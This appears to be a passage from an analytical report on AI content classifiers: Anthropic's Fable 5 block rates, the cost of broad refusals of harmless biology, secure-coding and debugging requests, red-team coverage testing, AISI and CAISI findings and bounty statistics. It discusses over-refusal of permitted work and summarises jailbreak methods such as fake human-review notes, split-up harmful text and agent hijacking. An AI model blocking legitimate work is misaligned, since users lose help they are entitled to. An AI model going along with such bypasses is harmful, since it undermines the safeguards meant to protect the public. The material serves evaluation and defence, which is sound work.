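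Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing on three Anthropic products. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those were the only two kinds of block, cybersecurity accounted for roughly three-quarters of the blocks on Fable 5.1, since 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%.

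Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged requests still go to the same Opus models.

Fable and Mythos are the same model, so the difference between their test scores roughly measures how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The loss is larger than these scores suggest for anyone who works mainly on a blocked subject. In most of these tests, an Opus model took over when the safeguards intervened, so the loss also depends on how good the replacement is.

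### Why the percentages can't be compared

Anthropic has reported blocks as a share of sessions, as a share of traffic, and as a percentage drop within a subject. The same change in a classifier can look large or tiny depending on which measure a company reports.

Suppose a service has 1,000 sessions of 20 questions each. Twenty of the sessions belong to biologists, who ask only about biology. Another 20 people ask one casual biology question each. At first, the classifier blocks 90% of both groups' biology questions. Then the developer changes the rules so that all the casual questions get through, but the classifier still blocks 90% of the biologists' questions.

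| Measure | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions blocked | 378 of 20,000 (1.9%) | 360 of 20,000 (1.8%) | 5% |
| Sessions with at least one block | 38 of 1,000 (3.8%) | 20 of 1,000 (2.0%) | 47% |
| Biology questions blocked | 378 of 420 (90%) | 360 of 420 (86%) | 5% |
| Casual biology questions blocked | 18 of 20 (90%) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 100% |

The developer could truthfully announce a reduction of 5%, 47% or 100%, but a biologist who read any of these announcements would find that nothing had changed.

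Anthropic has given two descriptions of what its 85% reduction covers. In August, it applied the figure to biology-related switches across its products. In the Fable 5.1 announcement, it applied the figure only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the second description is accurate, the total number of biology blocks may have fallen by much less than 85%.

The launch figure for Fable 5, just under 5% of sessions, isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's production system flagged in 2025, because a session contains many requests. The hundredfold difference therefore doesn't show that Fable 5 was a hundred times stricter. If every session had 40 requests and the flags were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to only 0.13% of requests. The true share could be much higher, because flags aren't independent and a virologist may set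 off one after another. The two systems also covered different subjects.

Anthropic's two successive 60% reductions in cybersecurity blocks can't simply be combined. Together they would leave 16% of the original number, but Anthropic measured the first per session in Claude Code and the second across three products. Fable 5.2 seems to block much less than Fable 5 did, but the published figures don't make clear how much less, or for which users.

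### Was it worth it?

Anthropic's best argument is that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed the model for everyone. A biologist whose question went to Opus 4.8 in June got the same answer she would have got during that delay, so broad blocking left few people worse off.

Anthropic also had evidence that the biology risk was serious. Its system card describes an exercise in which teams of biologists and AI specialists had 16 hours with Mythos 5 to plan a defence of rice crops against an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams of general biologists did better than all three teams that included plant disease specialists. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Such help could be valuable to a weapons programme, but legitimate biologists also lose it when a classifier blocks them.

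Critics can reply that Anthropic could have launched with narrower blocks. The company rewrote its biology rules within two months, and it could perhaps have done some of that work before launch. The timing argument also doesn't apply to the July retraining, which made a product worse for ordinary programming when people were already using it.

The case for cyber defenders is stronger still. Moussouris argues that software bugs remain whether or not a model's safeguards make them harder to find, and that "trigger-happy guardrails" hurt defenders while adversaries carry on. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks says in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) that a capability only 200 organisations have does little for the industry as a whole.

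Whether the critics are right depends largely on what attackers can already do without Fable. If another available model can find the same flaw, blocking Fable hinders defenders and barely slows attackers. If only Fable can find it, the block may delay attackers, though it also leaves the flaw unfixed. Anthropic accepts this distinction, and said in July that it aimed to block only the discovery of vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss. It moved much closer to its critics' position by allowing vulnerability finding on Fable 5.1. Other models may have caught up by then, in which case the earlier restriction could have been right when Anthropic imposed it.

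In biology, whether broad blocking is justified depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose it turned away a million harmless requests and each refusal wasted two minutes of the user's time. Users would lose about 33,000 hours, or 17 years of full-time work. If the blocks also reduced the chance of an attack that would kill a million people by one in a million, they would save one life on average, and many people would accept that trade. But if a tenth of the refusals each set a researcher back a whole day, the loss would rise to about 400 years of work, some of it on treatments that would also have saved lives.

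The broad biology block at launch seems defensible as a temporary measure, because the possible harm was large and Anthropic narrowed the block within weeks. The blocks on secure coding and debugging are much harder to defend, because they did little to stop attackers and discouraged people from using the best available model to make their software safer.

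## How do red teams look for gaps, and what does a clean result show?

A developer has to test both whether a content classifier correctly judges what it reads and whether it reads everything it should. Neither test can replace the other. If red teamers type all their prompts into a website, they won't learn that the phone app drops the last pages of a long PDF. And a classifier can receive every word of a request in Welsh and still misjudge it.

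Cunningham and colleagues report that software bugs acted as jailbreaks while Anthropic was developing its classifiers. They recommend testing the product end to end, because even a perfect classifier fails if a configuration error keeps content from reaching it.

### How to test coverage

A coverage test needs no harmful content and no skill at jailbreaking. For the hospital's assistant, it could work like this:

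1. The developer lists every route into the product (the ward website, the phone app, the interface that other hospital software uses) and every field that can carry content, from the system prompt to the model's reply.
2. A script sends harmless text through each combination, with a different random code in each. One code goes on the last page of a long PDF, another in a dummy record in the drug database.
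3. The script looks for each code in the log of what the classifier received.
4. On each route, the script also sends a harmless phrase that the developer has told the system to block, to confirm that a flag really stops the exchange.
5. The developer repeats all this after every change to the product, such as a new file type, tool or region.

Antivirus companies use a trick like the one in step 4. They agreed that their products would treat a short, harmless file, called the EICAR test file, as a virus. Customers can use it to check that a scanner is working without handling real malware.

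The results might look like this (the example is invented):

| Code hidden in | Website | Phone app | Interface for other software |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | Received | Received | Received |
| Last page of a long PDF | Received | Missing | Received |
| Drug database record | Received | Received | Missing |
| Model's reply | Received | Received | Received |

Twelve tests have found two gaps, and the developer can interpret the results without statistics. Tests of judgement are much less conclusive, because a classifier that catches an attack once may miss it the next time.

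The test covers only the routes on the list, though, so it can't reveal a gap in one that everyone has forgotten. The script should also use an ordinary customer's account, since a company may exempt its own staff from some checks. A linear probe has no log of text to search, so the developer would instead have to confirm that the probe produced a score for the tokens in question.

### What government testers found in 2025

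Outside testers can find routes that the developer's list leaves out. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have done much of this work. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a collaboration in which AISI began attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.

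OpenAI gave AISI far more access than a customer gets:

- prototypes of safeguards that it hadn't released;
- versions of the models with some of their guardrails removed;
- the internal policy on biological misuse;
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations;
- the option to switch off individual safeguards, so that AISI could test the others separately.

It also turned off the system that bans accounts. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations for AISI to test.

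AISI's work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI sorts its fixes into engineering changes to the product, corrections to how the software enforced policy, and classifier retraining, but doesn't say how many there were of each. As part of the retraining, OpenAI improved its monitors against a set of universal jailbreaks that AISI had found by hand and with automated tools.

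For coverage, AISI's most important finding was that the product's configuration let harmful content enter or leave in several ways without triggering moderation. Retraining a classifier can't fix that, and a test that sent prompts straight to the classifier would never have revealed it.

CAISI found a different kind of weakness in ChatGPT agent by combining two conventional security flaws with a method of hijacking the agent. The flaws had at first looked useless to an attacker, but the combined attack worked about half the time and could have let someone impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A team that tested only the software or only the AI model could easily have dismissed the danger.

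Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI similar access, including live classifier scores and versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully guarded. The vulnerabilities listed in Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) are nearly all failures of judgement. In one, a false note claiming that a person had reviewed the exchange could get the exchange past an early classifier. This is an extreme case of a classifier relying on stated context, and Anthropic has patched the vulnerability.

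The institutes also found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges. Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards instead of patching that one attack. Anthropic doesn't say what the new structure was, but the institutes found other attacks that split harmful text into harmless-looking pieces, and vulnerability to such attacks was one of the weaknesses that led to the exchange classifier.

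Both companies wrote their own accounts and had reason to present the work as a success. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that AISI received in-depth access, including to non-public tools and safeguard details. According to OpenAI, AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off a large number of flags, so an ordinary user who tried it would probably have lost their account.

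### Later rounds in 2026

AISI's red team has kept finding universal jailbreaks, but Computer Weekly reports that the time needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies puts the team's success rate against leading models at 100%.

In spring 2026, AISI tested the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the red team found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied. This is probably the same attack that, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, took about six hours.

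OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks for this next model in every round of testing up to its July launch, often within hours. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact, and some worked on long tasks such as developing exploits. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the ones AISI reported, but AISI expects to find similar ones.

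These results look worse than those of 2025, when AISI said that attacks had become hard to find, but the 2025 work was on biology, and cyber misuse seems harder to detect. On OpenAI's difficult test sets, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biology cases and only 80.6% of the cyber cases, though one set may be harder than the other. A criminal would also have none of the information that let AISI's testers work faster: the exact policy, the monitor's reasoning and an immediate view of how the classifiers had labelled each attempt.

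In OpenAI's own search for jailbreaks, four private red-teaming organisations had worked on GPT-5.6 for over a month, and automated attacks had used more than 700,000 GPU hours. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks using the best automated jailbreak, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without one. With the same jailbreak and the safeguards on, it solved 10.0% at first and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

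That zero shows that the fix worked against one attack, but AISI's experience with the same model suggests that it is little evidence about the next one. Retesting is still necessary because a later change can undo a fix. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran the jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that its safeguards still covered them.

It is unclear how much of this outside testing will continue. In September 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models before US authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release but not Claude Mythos 5.1. CAISI could do more of the testing, but The Indian Express puts CAISI's funding for the year at about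 $10 million, while AISI has £360 million in public backing. If AISI never received a model, the lack of a reported jailbreak from AISI is not a clean result.

### How Anthropic's bounty worked

Anthropic's main evidence for its production classifiers comes from the bounty programme that Cunningham and colleagues had already used to compare the earlier designs. The programme pays outsiders for a single method that gets detailed answers to eight questions about weapons.

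Grading had to be automatic because participants sent hundreds of thousands of queries. An unguarded model wrote a reference answer to each question. Language models turned these answers into lists of key points, called rubrics, and then checked how many of the points a jailbroken answer contained. An answer had to contain at least half of them to pass. As before, a vulnerability counted as high-risk only if its answers passed on more than five questions.

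The top reward rose from $25,000 to $35,000 during the work. By the time of the production test, Anthropic had also raised the rewards for methods that worked on many questions, lowered them for narrower ones, and added a 5% bonus for each especially detailed answer. Rewards affect what people look for, and a flat reward for any harmful answer would have given participants little reason to spend weeks on a universal method.

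Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours red-teaming the production system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no method that passed on all eight questions.

### What the bounty result shows

The result is good evidence that casual misuse will usually fail, because many people tried, with money at stake, and almost none made much progress. It is much weaker evidence that a determined expert would fail.

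If discoveries follow a Poisson distribution, one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.13 to 28 per million. Testers found, in 695,000 queries, four attacks that worked on all eight questions against the separate classifiers Anthropic used earlier. At that rate, testers of the production system would have found 1.1 such attacks on average, and none about 32% of the time. So the clean result doesn't establish that the production system resists universal jailbreaks better than the design it replaced.

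By the same reasoning, finding no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours rules out, with 95% confidence, an average of more than about one per 580 hours. But 580 hours is only about fourteen weeks of full-time work for one person, and a serious weapons programme could easily put in that much time.

Even this overstates the evidence, because participants sent an attempt every 32 seconds on average, and many of these attempts were probably small variations on the same idea.

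Participants also differ from attackers. Few people are skilled at both jailbreaking and weapons science, and those who are may not want to compete for a $35,000 prize. Someone with a working jailbreak might prefer to keep it or sell it. In other ways, participants had an easier task than attackers would. Anthropic gave them sample questions with rubrics, so they could tell a good answer from a plausible wrong one, and they presumably didn't have to worry about losing their accounts.

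A fixed testing period is also a problem because attackers can keep trying after it ends. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* therefore reports some results by the number of attempts the attacker gets, and the model passes at n attempts only if it resists all n. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the model blocks 99.9% of attempts on average however many the attacker makes, but its chance of resisting all of them falls from 99% at 10 attempts to 37% at 1,000 and less than 1% at 5,000.

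### When experts try the same system

The best reason for caution about the production system's clean bounty result is that an earlier system's clean result proved misleading. Anthropic had put that system, a cascade of two text classifiers, through the same kind of bounty, and in 569,000 queries nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions. But Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert red teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. They report no comparable expert result for the production system, so its clean record could be misleading in the same way.

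*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth et al., 2025) reports a similar gap in a pipeline of open models. On one set of harmful requests, the pipeline stopped every generic attack, but attacks designed for it succeeded 71% of the time.

Two tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in summer 2026 also point in opposite directions. The nonprofit FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak in each of four models, using a toolkit that automatically combines known techniques. Its results appear in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026):

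| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58, or $24 for cybersecurity alone |

Yet AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round, often within hours. Both results can be correct, because OpenAI had worked to block the jailbreaks AISI reported by the time the model launched, FAR.AI's toolkit used mostly familiar techniques, and AISI's experts had inside information. FAR.AI says its result does not certify that the model is safe.

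These tests are still useful, particularly for comparing models. All four models faced the same attacks under the same conditions, so the hundredfold difference in cost is informative even if the dollar figures are rough. The difference is also large enough that small errors in the method don't matter, which isn't true of Anthropic's comparison of 13 vulnerabilities against 2. A bad result is much easier to interpret than a good one, since a single working jailbreak proves that a gap exists.

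Anthropic values bounties for the number and variety of reports they bring in, and expert teams for finding subtle attacks that require deep technical knowledge. A company that can afford only one should probably choose based on the harm it fears most. A bounty suits a product whose main problem is thousands of amateur fraudsters, while an expert team is more important for biological weapons, where one capable group could be enough to cause serious harm.

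### What counts as a jailbreak?

A claim that nobody has found a universal jailbreak also depends on what the word means, and testers use it differently.

| Who uses it | What an attack has to do |
|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, in their definition | Work consistently on a majority of the questions in a domain |
| Cunningham and colleagues, in their main result | Get detailed answers to all eight questions |
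| FAR.AI | Succeed on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain |
| OpenAI, for its private testers | Produce prohibited output on multiple examples, before further tests on longer tasks |

The one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's production system worked on at least six of the eight questions, so it looks like a universal jailbreak under the first definition, though it isn't one under the second. Readers who see only "no universal jailbreak" could easily miss this difference. The second, stricter definition suits long weapons projects, but a person who gets six of the eight answers may be able to find the other two elsewhere.

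A public dispute about Fable 5 concerned the more basic question of what counts as a jailbreak. Shortly after the launch in June 2026, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" the model and posted screenshots of answers on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. In Anthropic's view, a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. It said Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it had refused. Anthropic added that some of the outputs didn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, already public information.

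Anthropic is right that getting a model to answer is different from getting past a separate classifier. If the answers were harmless, the classifier was working correctly when it didn't block them. But the company was applying its own definition to its own product. It also said that a review of recent usage had found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce dangerous content. That is only mildly reassuring, because a jailbreak good enough to get past the classifiers might also go undetected in the review.

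### A scale for severity

In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks in cybersecurity, on which it is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic bases the rating on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for help that significantly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
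- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work scores zero.

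The four scores add up to a provisional level. Reviewers can raise this level but can't lower it. They may raise it, for example, if there is no quick fix or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to use.

A jailbreak's rating can therefore change over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw when it became public in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been rated severe. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0. The Amazon report that led to export controls on Fable 5 would presumably also have scored very low, since weaker models could find the same flaws.

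An agreed scale would help governments and companies avoid treating every bypass as an emergency. Scoring a bypass by the harm it adds beyond what attackers can already do is sensible, but it makes the score depend on other companies' models. If one company's model is powerful and easy to jailbreak, attackers already have its capabilities, so similar failures at more careful companies score lower.

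Adding the scores is also questionable. A jailbreak that gives experts major help with one task could get the same total as one that scores a little on everything, although the first may be far more dangerous. The reviewers' power to raise a rating can correct this only if they use it.

Discoverability is the criterion most likely to mislead. It measures how hard the technique was to find for the person who reported it, but a hostile intelligence service may have found it first and kept it secret. AISI announced in February 2026 that it had automated the search for universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the months a specialist spent finding a technique may soon be a poor predictor of how long it will stay secret.
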